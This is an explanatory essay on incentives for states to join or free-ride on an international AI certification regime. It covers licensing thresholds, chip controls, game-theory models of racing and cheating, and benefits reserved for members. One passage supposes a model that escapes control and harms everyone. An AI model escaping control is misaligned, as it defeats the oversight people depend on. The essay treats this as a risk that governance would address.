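# Incentives for States to Join or Free-Ride on an International AI Certification Regime

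## What an AI certification regime would ask of states

Under an international AI certification regime, an international body would attest that a state regulates advanced AI to an agreed standard, and other states would attach consequences to the result, mainly in trade. No such regime exists as of December 2026. AI products and the harm they can do cross borders easily, so even a government that regulates its own companies well is exposed to harm from poorly regulated companies elsewhere. Regulation is also expensive, and a government that skips it still gets some of the safety its neighbours pay for. Certification would have to bring enough benefit to persuade such a government to regulate.

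*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out the fullest version of the idea. It focuses on frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models capable enough to endanger public safety.

### Certifying a model, a firm or a state

Certifying something means checking it against a published standard and vouching for the result, so that people who cannot run the check themselves can rely on it. Forestry has a well-developed system, in which more than forty organisations audit timber businesses against the standards of the Forest Stewardship Council. Another body audits those organisations, and customers see only the label. Governments also have uses for certification. *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, a 2026 paper on connecting national AI rules, describes it as political cover for regulators who want to rely on an accredited third party's checks.

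AI certification can cover an individual system or the way a company manages AI. The European Union's AI Act applies to individual systems, and *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) describes the conformity assessments that organisations must carry out on high-risk ones. Companies can also seek certification under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, for which outside auditors examine their policies, procedures and lines of responsibility for AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that this certificate shows that a company has a documented and audited process for handling AI risks, but not that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair.

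Jurisdictional certification applies to a state. The certifier checks whether the country's law contains the agreed rules and whether its regulator can enforce them, without having to examine any model. Like a company certificate, a state's certificate leaves a gap, because a certified state may still contain a firm that breaks the rules. The certificate does offer some assurance that a competent authority with legal powers is watching that firm. Settling for this makes administrative sense because developers release new models all the time, while the number of states barely changes, and because only a state can fine a company or shut down a data centre.

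### How the 2023 proposal would work

Trager and colleagues assume that the leading AI states have started to license and supervise AI companies at home. Regulators in those states would help other countries build similar agencies. A group of states would then found an International AI Organization (IAIO), which would work with national regulators to write minimum standards for data centres, AI firms and the regulatory systems that oversee them.

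The IAIO would next audit each jurisdiction's laws and its practical capacity to enforce them, probably by asking whether the system achieves a defined set of outcomes. A state that passed would receive a certificate, which it could lose if it let its enforcement lapse. Members would enforce the IAIO's decisions through their domestic trade law, as the IAIO itself would have no power to punish anyone. They would restrict AI imports from uncertified jurisdictions and could also withhold chips from them. The arrangement borrows from the bodies that oversee aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering.

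*Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a shorter account of the plan by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests that a few major players could start the regime with only partial agreement on standards. Countries too poor or too small to run a technical regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor their firms, but would still impose any legal penalties themselves. Trager and colleagues are less definite about who should govern the organisation. They doubt that it belongs inside the United Nations, because the permanent members of the Security Council have diverging interests in AI, and they raise the possibility of reserving board seats for whichever states are most advanced at the time.

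They also hoped states could agree on the structure within six months of a global summit. Three years later, governments are still discussing whether to begin. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked member states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for AI risks with independent oversight. The next day, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he told the Security Council that this meant agreeing on common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of evaluating them. A certifier would need these baselines and methods before it could certify anyone.

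The new institution closest to a certification regime is the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries, including China, Russia and Brazil, signed its founding agreement in July 2026 (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026). Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists the organization's aims as cooperation, governance and AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair", but does not mention audits or certificates. Researchers have begun to grade countries unofficially. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) grades them partly on whether they have signed regulatory cooperation arrangements on AI and whether they have issued rulings on foreign AI providers, but a low grade carries no trade penalty.

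The assumption about domestic regulation has also held up only in part. In the United States, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists presidential measures from 2025 that focus on deregulatory review, exports and data centres, along with a voluntary federal risk framework. In September 2026, at President Trump's invitation, American AI executives signed an agreement that The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes as mainly about self-regulation. The United States would probably have to pass a licensing law before an IAIO had much to certify there.

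### The licensing duties

A certified state would have to license three kinds of activity. The table lists the duties as Trager and colleagues sketched them. Their proposal measures the size of a training run in floating point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs while training a model.

| Who needs a licence | Trigger suggested in 2023 | What the state would demand |
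|---|---|---|
| The developer of a frontier model, for that project | More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance details of the training method, data and hardware; a risk evaluation by the firm or a third party; protection against unauthorised copying or modification |
| An AI firm | Training above some amount of compute, which the proposal leaves open | Proof of security; adherence to guidance on sharing models; a record of past compliance |
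| A data centre and its operator | More than 1,000 data-centre-grade chips | Refusal of service to unlicensed firms and projects; an account of all such chips bought; strong cybersecurity; reports on customers who train frontier models or put them to high-risk uses |

Enforcement would depend largely on licensing data centres. A developer who hides a project from the regulator still needs somewhere to run it, and the data centre's operator could lose its own licence. Regulators would also need technical ways to confirm that a project ran on the hardware its developer declared. Trager and colleagues expect some developers to split a run across several sites to keep each below the limit, which is one reason they want operators to report on their customers.

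Beyond licensing, a state would legislate penalties for irresponsible development and release, and give the IAIO enough information to audit its regulatory system. The IAIO could also keep a register of where AI chips are and who owns them.

The numbers in the table are now outdated. The training limit was low even in 2023. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, estimates that GPT-4, which was already public by then, took 2.1×10²⁵ FLOP to train, or 21 times the limit. It estimates that xAI's later model Grok 4 took about 5×10²⁶, 500 times the limit. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10²⁷, roughly a thousand times the limit, according to New York Times figures that Parekh (2026) cites in *AI*.

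Data centres have outgrown their threshold by a similar margin. Epoch AI has put one Amazon site, built for Anthropic, at the equivalent of about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and a November 2026 entry in its *Our latest work* ranks SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee first. The same entry puts Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, which should still be roughly 50,000 H100 equivalents.

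A revised regime would therefore need new thresholds. If the threshold stayed fixed, the number of licences would grow rapidly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected around 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, and concluded that regulators must either cope with such numbers or keep raising the threshold. But algorithms are improving, so developers need less computation each year to reach a given level of ability. A threshold that rose with the largest training runs would eventually let through models as dangerous as those that once required a licence. Trager and colleagues accept that the threshold would have to move as algorithms improve, but do not say whose view would prevail in a dispute over it. A government weighing membership would have to consider that other states could later help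 to tighten its obligations.

### Civilian AI, and who sees the secrets

The proposal covers only civilian AI, leaving out systems that a state builds under its own direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence and intelligence. Trager and colleagues defend this limit partly by arguing that private companies lead the field. In 2022, American firms invested about $47 billion in AI and the American government about $3 billion. They also regard arms control as slow and often unsuccessful, and do not want civilian rules to wait for it. Monitoring methods that worked on companies might later work for military agreements. This limit leaves an obvious loophole, because a government could move a project under military control.

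Under the IAIO design, each country's regulator would examine that country's firms, and the IAIO would examine the regulators. National regulators would do this work instead of international inspectors to protect the firms' secrets, which is why Trager and colleagues call the domestic agency a "firewall". Anyone who evaluates a frontier model thoroughly is likely to learn things a competitor would pay for, such as its algorithms, how its training data was prepared, or the settings of the training run. Staff can carry that knowledge home, and hackers can steal it from files.

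Some information would still get through the firewall. To set a sensible computing threshold, for example, the standard-setters need to know roughly how efficient the best algorithms have become. They could estimate this from a model's test scores and the computation it used, without seeing the algorithms. Other standards may depend on knowledge that a frontier state refuses to share. That state could recommend a rule without giving its technical reasons, but other members would have to take the rule on trust, and Trager and colleagues concede that unexplained advice may be less persuasive. The firewall makes the regime easier for frontier states to accept, but it also makes the certifier depend on what their regulators choose to tell it.

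The usual alternative is an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose own staff visit nuclear sites and whose findings can go to the UN Security Council. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, and need not be as capable as the people they inspect, whereas AI capabilities offer nothing comparable to count. This difficulty would remain under the IAIO, but it would fall to domestic regulators, who at least have legal powers over the firms. Nuclear safeguards under the Non-Proliferation Treaty also verify only the declarations of states without nuclear weapons, while an AI inspectorate would have to start with the most powerful states. Nor would an inspectorate bring stronger enforcement, since the IAEA works by consent and cannot enforce its findings alone, and *Hardware-Level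 Governance of AI Compute* (2026) expects any AI equivalent to face the same constraint. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) suggests a hybrid, in which a multilateral body certifies compliance through checks built into the chips and conducts audits when someone disputes the result.

### Which states matter

The states whose companies build frontier models matter most, because the regime exists to govern those companies. Today these states are mainly the United States and China. A low threshold for training compute would widen the group. Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk, includes models from the French company Mistral and from Saudi Arabia's Aramco.

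States that control chip supply matter for a different reason. Of the main ingredients of AI (algorithms, data and computing power), Trager and colleagues judge computing power the easiest to control internationally, because two countries cannot hold the same chip. The supply chain also depends on a few countries. American firms design most of the leading chips, Taiwan manufactures them, and the Netherlands supplies the most advanced lithography machines. Refusing to sell chips to non-members would have little effect without these governments. Countries that chips pass through would also need to cooperate. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that trade data suggest smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia.

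An import ban costs an outsider only the sales it would otherwise have made in that market, so bans by large markets matter more. The European Union has far fewer frontier developers than the United States, but a certificate requirement there would matter to any company that sells AI to Europeans. The same requirement in a dozen small economies might not change any company's plans.

The regime would also involve the states that host data centres, whose regulators would license the operators. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Nearly a fifth has gone elsewhere, which would easily be enough for large training runs if a developer could gather it in one place.

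The United States belongs to all four groups, so its absence would weaken the regime more than any other state's. China builds, buys and hosts on a large scale, but its chip supply is more exposed to disruption than America's, according to research that Stewart summarises. Most other governments have little to license today and matter mainly because a developer or data-centre company could move to their countries.

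## What free-riding is, and how it differs from racing and cheating

A public good is something people can enjoy whether or not they help provide it, and which one person can enjoy without leaving less for anyone else. Clean air is the usual example. Some of the safety that comes from regulating AI is also a public good. If the United States stopped an American company from releasing a model that could help terrorists make a pathogen, Canadians would be safer too, and the US government could not withhold that safety from them. If Canada meanwhile let its own developers do as they pleased, it would be free-riding, because it would enjoy the safety that other countries' restraint produces without accepting the burden of restraint itself.

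*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) builds a theory of treaties around this temptation. Barrett points out that once countries cooperate over a shared resource, each can do even better by dropping out while the others continue. A government can make its taxpayers pay for street lighting, but nobody can make a state join a treaty, and a member can withdraw. The agreement therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that its members stay because it is in their interest.

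### Telling the three apart

Free-riding is one way to undermine a certification regime. A state could also stay outside to race, developing AI while the members slow down so that it can overtake them. Or it could join and cheat, getting a certificate while breaking the rules it is certified as following. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) likewise distinguishes free-riding on others' safety investments from competition that undermines safety directly.

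The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A free-rider would like the regime to succeed and objects only to the cost, so a modest trade advantage might win it over. A racer wants the lead, so an offer to pay for its regulator would not address its reason for staying out. It might join if it could be sure that its rival was accepting the same limits. A cheat already has its certificate, and making the certificate more valuable only gives it more to protect. Better inspection or a harsher response to discovery would do more to change its behaviour.

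Outsiders may struggle to tell why a government refuses to license its data centres. It might want to save money, attract business or hide a military programme, or all three at once.

### Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt and chicken

Game theory describes these situations with a few standard games. In each, two states choose between restraining their AI developers and pressing ahead.

| Game | Best choice if the other state restrains | Best choice if the other state presses ahead | Where the two end up |
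|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Press ahead | Press ahead | Both press ahead, though both would prefer mutual restraint |
| Stag hunt | Restrain | Press ahead | Both restrain, or both press ahead |
| Chicken | Press ahead | Restrain | One restrains and the other benefits |

The stag hunt takes its name from two hunters who can catch a stag only if both keep to the plan, while either can catch a hare alone. In chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve.

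Free-riding resembles the game of chicken when both states fear a disaster so much that either would regulate alone if it had to, though each would prefer the other to do it. If they fear it less, neither will regulate alone, and they face a prisoner's dilemma.

Whether racing is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends on how the prize compares with the danger. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose a careful or an accelerated programme. Accelerating improves a country's chance of arriving first but creates a danger that both countries bear. Suppose arriving first is worth 100, arriving second is worth 20, and a careful country has a 30% chance of beating an accelerated one. If both are careful, each can expect 60. A country that accelerates alone can expect 76, minus the expected harm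 from the danger. If that harm is below 16, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, and both countries accelerate and end up worse off than if both had been careful. If it is above 16, the race is a stag hunt, and neither country wants to accelerate first. But if one does, the danger already exists, so the other does better by accelerating too, which restores its chance of arriving first to 50%.

Several writers think AI has already passed the point where racing stops being a prisoner's dilemma and becomes a stag hunt. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence, decisive military advantage and the will to survive, also imply that the race is extremely dangerous. They call it a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives a rule for when the change happens. If disaster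 is as bad as victory is good, the chance of disaster has to exceed 50% before mutual restraint can hold. If disaster is nine times as bad, 10% is enough. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, is more pessimistic about AI governance, but he too treats the prisoner's dilemma as dependent on the payoffs.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a more detailed model, in which two firms adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the risk of disaster is low, both firms race. At moderate risk they may race or hold back, and at high risk racing all the way is no longer an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

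A state that cheats makes much the same calculation as one that races, except that its rival believes the agreement is still working. If a secret head start is worth more than the danger it creates, members face a prisoner's dilemma inside the regime. If it is worth less, a member that trusts the others to comply has no reason to cheat.

Most real problems fit more than one game. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to match 604 multi-actor AI risks to six standard games, and each risk fitted three of them on average. The paper itself associates races with the prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship with chicken, and the adoption of safe practices with the stag hunt. A certification regime would have to deal with all of these. Its audits could provide the reassurance that states need in a stag hunt, and trade consequences could change the payoffs in a prisoner's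 dilemma.

### When joining pays

A government deciding whether to join can add up the gains on one side and the losses on the other. Joining pays when

B + A + P ≥ C + L

- B is the extra safety the state gets from its own joining. It leaves out the safety that the other members produce anyway.
- A is the value of member-only benefits, such as easier access to chips.
- P is the value of the penalties that the state avoids by joining, such as a ban on its AI exports.
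- C is the cost of compliance. It covers the regulator's budget and the business that firms lose by taking more care. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a developer that delays a release for further testing may lose market share to less cautious competitors.
- L is the strategic loss, meaning the military or technological ground that the state gives up to rivals.

Under this participation condition, a free-rider stays out because C is larger than B, while L may be close to zero. For a racer, L is the largest term. A cheat joins, so it receives A and avoids P, but it escapes most of C and L. Raising A and P therefore makes both honest and dishonest membership more attractive. The economist William Nordhaus's proposed climate club relies mainly on P, in the form of a tariff on outsiders.

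The terms are hard to measure, and a government must avoid counting a loss twice. For example, a firm's lost sales belong under C and the state's lost lead belongs under L. B depends on how many states have already joined, and it can jump when one more member makes the arrangement viable.

### Why a group of four holds together

Suppose there are ten identical states, with no trade benefits, penalties or strategic rivalry. Each member that restrains its developers loses 10, and every state, including that member, gains 3. A state acting alone would lose 10 and gain 3, and three acting together would each lose 10 and gain 9. With four members, each loses 10 and gains 12, so restraint is worthwhile only for groups of four or more. The members decide jointly whether to restrain their developers, and they stop if the group is too small for a net gain.

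Barrett and other economists use two conditions to judge whether such an agreement can last. It has internal stability if no member would gain by leaving, and external stability if no outsider would gain by joining.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that left would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 12 |
| 7 | 11 | 21 | 18 |
| 10 | 20 | – | 27 |

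Only the group of four meets both conditions. If one member left, the other three would give up, and its own payoff would fall from 2 to 0. If an outsider joined, its payoff would fall from 12 to 5. In any larger group, a member gains 7 by leaving, because it saves 10 and loses only the 3 that its own restraint produced. A regime of all ten would therefore shrink towards four, even though every state in it is better off than any member of the smaller group. The ten states together get 80 from the group of four and would get 200 from full membership.

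The participation condition gives the same result. For a fourth state, joining turns a useless group of three into a working one, so B is 12, which exceeds the C of 10. A fifth state would add only 3 to its own safety by joining, so it would need another 7 from member-only benefits or avoided penalties before it joined.

The payoffs don't determine which four states join. Each state would rather be one of the six outsiders and get 12, so all ten might wait for others to join first, as in the game of chicken.

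The size of the stable group depends on the cost of restraint. If restraint cost 25, the stable group would have nine members, but full membership would be worth only 5 to each state. If it cost 4, full membership would be worth 26 to each, but the stable group would have only two members. Participation is therefore wider when states have less to gain from it. Barrett (1999), in *A Theory of Full International Cooperation*, finds that three countries can be too many for some problems, while 200 is few enough for others. Barrett (1994) is pessimistic about agreements on resources that many countries share.

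These results depend on assumptions that may not hold for AI. *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements* (Karp and Simon, 2012) traces the expectation of small groups to the particular formulas economists had chosen, and shows that other formulas allow large stable groups. So the number four illustrates how free-riding works and is not a forecast of how many states would join.

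The group also depends on a threat that may not be believable. Each of the four stays because the other three would stop restraining their developers if it left. But a government that had set up a licensing agency and trained inspectors would be unlikely to dismantle the agency because one partner had left. The leaver could then keep most of its safety without restraining its own developers. If the game is repeated, members can punish a leaver for a while and then resume cooperating, but the punishment also hurts them, so they have reason to forgive early. Barrett examined a repeated version in which countries can renegotiate in this way, and he still found that treaties could do little.

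### Whether AI safety adds up

In the ten-state example, each member's restraint adds 3, whatever the others do. Some AI harms probably follow roughly this pattern. If half the world's developers stopped their models from helping with fraud, there would presumably be less fraud, even if the other half did nothing.

A model that escapes control or gives many people access to a dangerous weapon is different, because one careless developer could harm everyone. Economists call this a weakest-link problem. Suppose each of the ten states gets 30 if all of them restrain their developers and nothing if even one does not. When nine have joined, the tenth nets 20 by joining and 0 by staying out, so it joins. When only eight have joined, neither of the other two wants to be the ninth. A state that stays out gets no safety from the others' restraint, so it has nothing to free-ride on, and the states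 face a stag hunt.

Caparrós and Finus (2020), in *Public good agreements under the weakest‐link technology*, find that when the weakest link determines the outcome, identical players do not need an agreement to coordinate their policies. Unequal players do need one, and it fails unless some of them pay others to take part. With such payments, the differences between players can help cooperation. For AI, this suggests that governments with the most to lose might have to pay for inspectors or computing in less worried countries.

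The weakest link also has to be capable of causing a disaster. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the risk of disaster depends on how far the most advanced developer is ahead of safety research. In a model like this, a country with no advanced developers adds almost nothing by joining, while one frontier state that stays out can undo everyone else's efforts. A regime with four members out of ten would then be worth a great deal if it included all the frontier states, and perhaps nothing otherwise.

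*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) compares two extremes for projects building AI systems that design better successors. At one extreme, two projects are twice as dangerous as one. At the other, a second project adds no danger, because the method is either fatal or harmless whoever tries it. Conitzer suspects the truth is somewhere in between. That seems right for AI in general, and it means a regime would face free-riding on everyday harms and a trust problem on catastrophic ones.

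### When one state is much larger

Real states differ from one another far more than the ten in the example. Suppose five of the ten merged. The merged state would have five sets of developers to restrain, at a total cost of 50. Restraining each set would give 3 to each of the state's five parts, for a total of 75 across all five sets, so the state would restrain its developers even if no other state did. The five remaining small states would get 15 each without doing anything.

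Large states therefore have more reason to provide a public good, and small ones have more opportunity to free-ride on them. In AI, the United States is the obvious large state, since it accounts for most of the world's recent growth in computing power and has many of the people an accident would harm. But the example left out L, which matters because the countries large enough to gain from their own restraint, chiefly the United States and China, are also each other's main rivals. A frontier state has to consider how its rival would use the time if it held back, whereas a small country can free-ride without much thought for its strategic position.

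### The advantage of defecting first

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) studies chips that could prove how their owners use them. Aarne and Petrie consider two rival powers that have agreed to limit AI development, and ask when either would gain by secretly breaking the agreement. They assume that once the other side finds out, it abandons the limits too and an open race follows.

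Set the value of continued cooperation at 1. Let V be the value of winning the race, d the chance that the race ends in disaster for both, and q the first defector's chance of winning if there is no disaster. Losing is worth nothing. Neither side gains by defecting as long as

V × (1 − d) × q < 1

Aarne and Petrie suggest that winning might be worth 1.5 times as much as cooperating, with a 10% chance of disaster. A state would then keep to the agreement unless it thought its chance of winning was above 74%, or about three times its chance of losing. If winning were worth twice as much as cooperating, a 56% chance of winning would be enough to tempt the state to break the agreement, unless the risk of disaster were also higher.

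How quickly a defection is detected largely determines q. If the other side notices at once, the race starts almost level and q stays near one half. If a defector can work in secret for a year, q could be much higher. In their model, Fudenberg and Koh likewise find that restraint is harder to sustain the longer firms can hide new capabilities.

The advantage of defecting first could grow over time even if no one cheats. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leader and a follower that is six months behind. At the start, a follower that secretly resumed work would need 12 months to catch up. Because both sides keep installing chips during the pause, that falls to less than six months after two years. The agreement remains worth keeping until about month 19, after which deterring a breakout costs more than cooperation is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends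 this to about month 32. These dates come from illustrative numbers, but the mechanism would apply to any regime that limits what states do with their chips while letting them accumulate more. A threshold that was safe in the first year might leave too little warning in the third.

The two-power model makes agreements look sturdier than they are because Aarne and Petrie treat losing to a rival as being as bad as a global catastrophe. They acknowledge that most governments would disagree. If losing were worth 0.4 instead of 0, the critical value of q in their main example would fall from 0.74 to about 0.65, because a defector that lost would still get something.

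They apply the same reasoning to joining. A state that is already ahead starts with a high q and has less reason to accept limits. With their main numbers, a leader with an 80% chance of winning would stay out, but would join if the risk of disaster rose to about 17%. The follower could also offer the leader concessions to make membership more attractive.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a different conclusion about leaders, which is that they can be more willing to pause than followers. In its model, two states decide whether to pause or race towards superintelligence, and racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe. When the states are evenly matched and the winner takes everything, the paper's formulas imply that each will keep to a mutual pause if catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. If one state has a 73% chance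 of winning, its threshold falls to 0.4 and the follower's rises to 2.8.

The disagreement comes from different assumptions about whether a leader that cooperates can still win. Aarne and Petrie assume that cooperation preserves the balance of power, so the leader gives up its chance of winning. Roussel and colleagues assume that a state that pauses can still win later, so the leader gives up much less. A certification regime like the one Trager and colleagues propose would license frontier development without stopping it, so it is closer to the second case. A leader might accept rules that slowed everyone equally but reject rules that let its rival catch up.

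### Whether a frightened state would act alone

All of this assumes that governments need outside incentives to restrain their developers. But a government that seriously feared an AI accident might regulate them whatever other countries did. If its own companies' mistakes would mostly harm its own citizens, B could exceed C and L without certificates or trade restrictions.

Conitzer shows that the objection can be correct. Suppose two states can each run an AI project that is worth 1 to the state running it and does expected damage r to both states, and that the damage from the two projects adds up. If r is 1.5, a state loses more from its own project than it gains, so it should refrain even if its rival goes ahead. If r is 0.75, each state runs its project despite the damage to itself, because it gains 1 and loses only 0.75. But each state also suffers from the other's project, so it loses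 1.5 in total and both end up worse off than if neither had gone ahead. The same is true for any r between 0.5 and 1.

That range widens as the number of states grows. In the ten-state example, a state that restrains itself gives up 10 and produces 30 in total benefits, of which it receives only 3. A government acting only in its own interest would need to receive more than 10. Domestic fear can therefore produce some restraint, but still far less than the states would choose together.

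The objection also fails where risks are not additive. If a rival is already running a project that might destroy both countries, a second project may add little danger, and the state that holds back loses the benefits without becoming safer. Conitzer compares this to neighbours sharing a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if living there alone, but if one is already burning candles, the other gains no safety by sitting in the dark. Roussel and colleagues' formulas suggest that, for evenly matched states, catastrophe has to be about 8.9 times as bad as victory is good before one will pause while the other races, compared with 1.6 times if the other pauses too.

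Acting alone might even increase the danger. In Gan's simulations, some domestic rules make the leading country's own programme safer but raise the risk for the world. This happens because the rules slow the leader late in the race, when the follower can catch up at a high level of capability.

Some developers have taken precautions without a treaty. *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several leading companies have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but it finds little evidence on how well these work over time. Fear of accidents at home can probably lead states to regulate the reliability of AI in hospitals or power grids, where most of the harm from lax rules would fall on the state itself. That fear is a weaker reason to limit frontier training, because much of the harm would fall abroad and a rival's decision matters as much as the state's own.

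## Benefits reserved for members

A government that would not restrict frontier training out of fear alone might do so in exchange for a benefit. Safety alone is not a sufficient incentive, because non-members enjoy much of it too. The regime therefore needs to offer a benefit that members can withhold from non-members.

Economists call a benefit reserved for members a club good if many members can share it. James Buchanan set out the theory in "An Economic Theory of Clubs" (1965), and Essential Scholars (2023) explains it through his example of a shared swimming pool. A bigger pool costs more to build and maintain, but each new member lowers the others' share of the cost. The best pool size and the best number of members depend on each other, so Buchanan solved for both at once. The pool needs a fence, since few people would pay to join if they could swim for free.

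According to *James Buchanan*, a retrospective in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Buchanan also wanted each person to pay exactly as much as he wished for a shared good, without an outside observer having to guess the amount. Anyone designing an AI regime faces a similar problem, having to guess how much each state values a benefit. A Gulf state building data centres and a poor country with unreliable electricity would put very different values on the same shipment of chips, so a regime might do better to let each state choose from several benefits.

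### How large the benefit has to be

In the ten-state example, a fifth state would be 7 worse off if it joined. A member-only benefit worth at least 7 would offset that loss, both for the fifth state and for every later one, since their costs and gains are the same. If all ten joined, each would get 20 from mutual restraint, plus the benefit.

Someone has to supply the benefit, though. Suppose the original four pay each of the other six states 7 to join. This costs 42 in total, or 10.5 for each of the four. Their payoff still rises from 2 to 9.5, so the deal is worth making. But the six holdouts get 27 each, which gives every state a reason to hold out.

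A club good costs less to extend to new members than cash does. Suppose a shared facility costs 30 to run however many states use it, and is worth 10 to each. With five members, each pays 6 and gains a net 4, which is too little to bring in the fifth. With ten, each pays 3 and gains a net 7, which is just enough to bring in the tenth. The same benefit can therefore be too weak to attract states to a small regime but strong enough to keep members in a large one.

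A benefit encourages a state to join only by as much as it exceeds what the state could get outside the regime. Suppose a state will join only if membership gains it at least 7. If a rival supplier offers something similar worth 5 with no obligations, a regime's benefit worth 7 adds only 2, and the regime would have to raise its offer to 12. If the state can already get the whole benefit elsewhere, the offer adds nothing.

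The table gives a rough judgement of six benefits that a regime might offer.

| Benefit | Who controls it | Can members withhold it? | Worth to a frontier state | Worth to other states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips and computing power | Chip companies and toolmakers, mostly in the United States and allied states; cloud companies | Yes for new chips and cloud services; no for chips already delivered | Little to the United States, a great deal to China | High for states building data centres |
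| Access to frontier models | A few companies, subject to their governments' export rules | Yes for models the company hosts; no once it publishes them | Low, since it has its own | High where price or restrictions limit use |
| Safety tools and incident warnings | Developers and government safety institutes | Yes, but withholding them makes accidents likelier | Moderate | High for states with few specialists |
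| Monitoring as a service | The certifier and cloud companies | Yes | High if it covers a rival | High for states too small to run a regulator |
| A say in standards | The members | Yes | High, but it must share control | Depends on the voting rules |
| A share of economic gains | Frontier states and their companies | Yes, until they pay it out | Negative, since it would pay | High for poor states |

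### Chips and computing power

The Secure Chips Agreement is the most direct offer of access to chips in return for regulation. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that its members refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that fails to meet agreed safeguards. An International AI Agency would help write the safeguards and check compliance. Unlike the IAIO, it would monitor companies and data centres as well as governments, and might eventually inspect them. Belfield takes the idea of making supply depend on safeguards from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars members from exporting nuclear material to states that do not comply with IAEA safeguards. A state that lost access to chips could regain it by complying again.

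Belfield proposes building the agreement in stages. Reports from six large companies could be enough to start a registry of advanced chips. Auditors would then trace the chips from owner to owner, and manufacturers would add features such as location checks. Members would not cut off states that stayed outside until the last stage. He and his co-authors estimate that about one chip in 400,000 is advanced enough to matter, so the restriction would cover few products.

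Chips suit this purpose because few companies make them. Belfield notes that each item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of nuclear exporters, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. Chips are also hard to stockpile because new generations make them obsolete within months or years. A state that passed its audit, bought a decade's supply and then abandoned the rules would fall behind.

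This last argument works better against a state that wants to lead in AI than against one that only wants to do as it likes. A state that left with a large data centre could keep using its old chips to train models as capable as those that recently needed a licence, and better algorithms would help it get more from the same hardware.

Renting out computing power gives the regime firmer control than selling chips, because the supplier keeps the hardware. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose that cloud companies verify their customers' identities, check how much computing they use and refuse those without a required licence. They expect billing records and basic technical data to be enough to recognise a large training run. They add that many countries would need to adopt the scheme, or developers would move to places with weaker oversight.

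Access to chips would matter most to states that import many of them. Belfield names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large importers that had no effective regulation of frontier AI in 2024 and might resent a new condition. China would have even more to gain, because American export controls give it no way to regain access to the best chips, but the agreement would. However, Belfield thinks an agency made up of American allies is more likely than one that includes China, because of the rivalry between the two powers, Chinese anger at the controls and American fear of espionage. If he is right, politics would rule out offering China chips in return for membership, the exchange that could do most to bring in a frontier state.

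### Chips for Peace

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes offering members chips along with other benefits. The United States and its democratic allies, which O'Keefe says account for more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain, would form the core of the scheme. Members would make three commitments: to regulate frontier AI at home, to share the benefits of safe AI, and to stop non-members from obtaining high-risk systems. Most states could join if they accepted all three. A member that broke the safety rules would risk expulsion, which would cut off its access to frontier hardware and software.

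The sharing commitment binds the states that gain most from AI, and compensates members for the burden of the other two commitments. Poorer members could choose cheap access to models, help adapting them to local needs, computing capacity to run them, training or cash. O'Keefe wants poorer members to design the commitment themselves, partly because many of them think similar promises in the nuclear field fell short. He also expects China to offer technology with fewer conditions, and it could now do so through the World AI Cooperation Organization.

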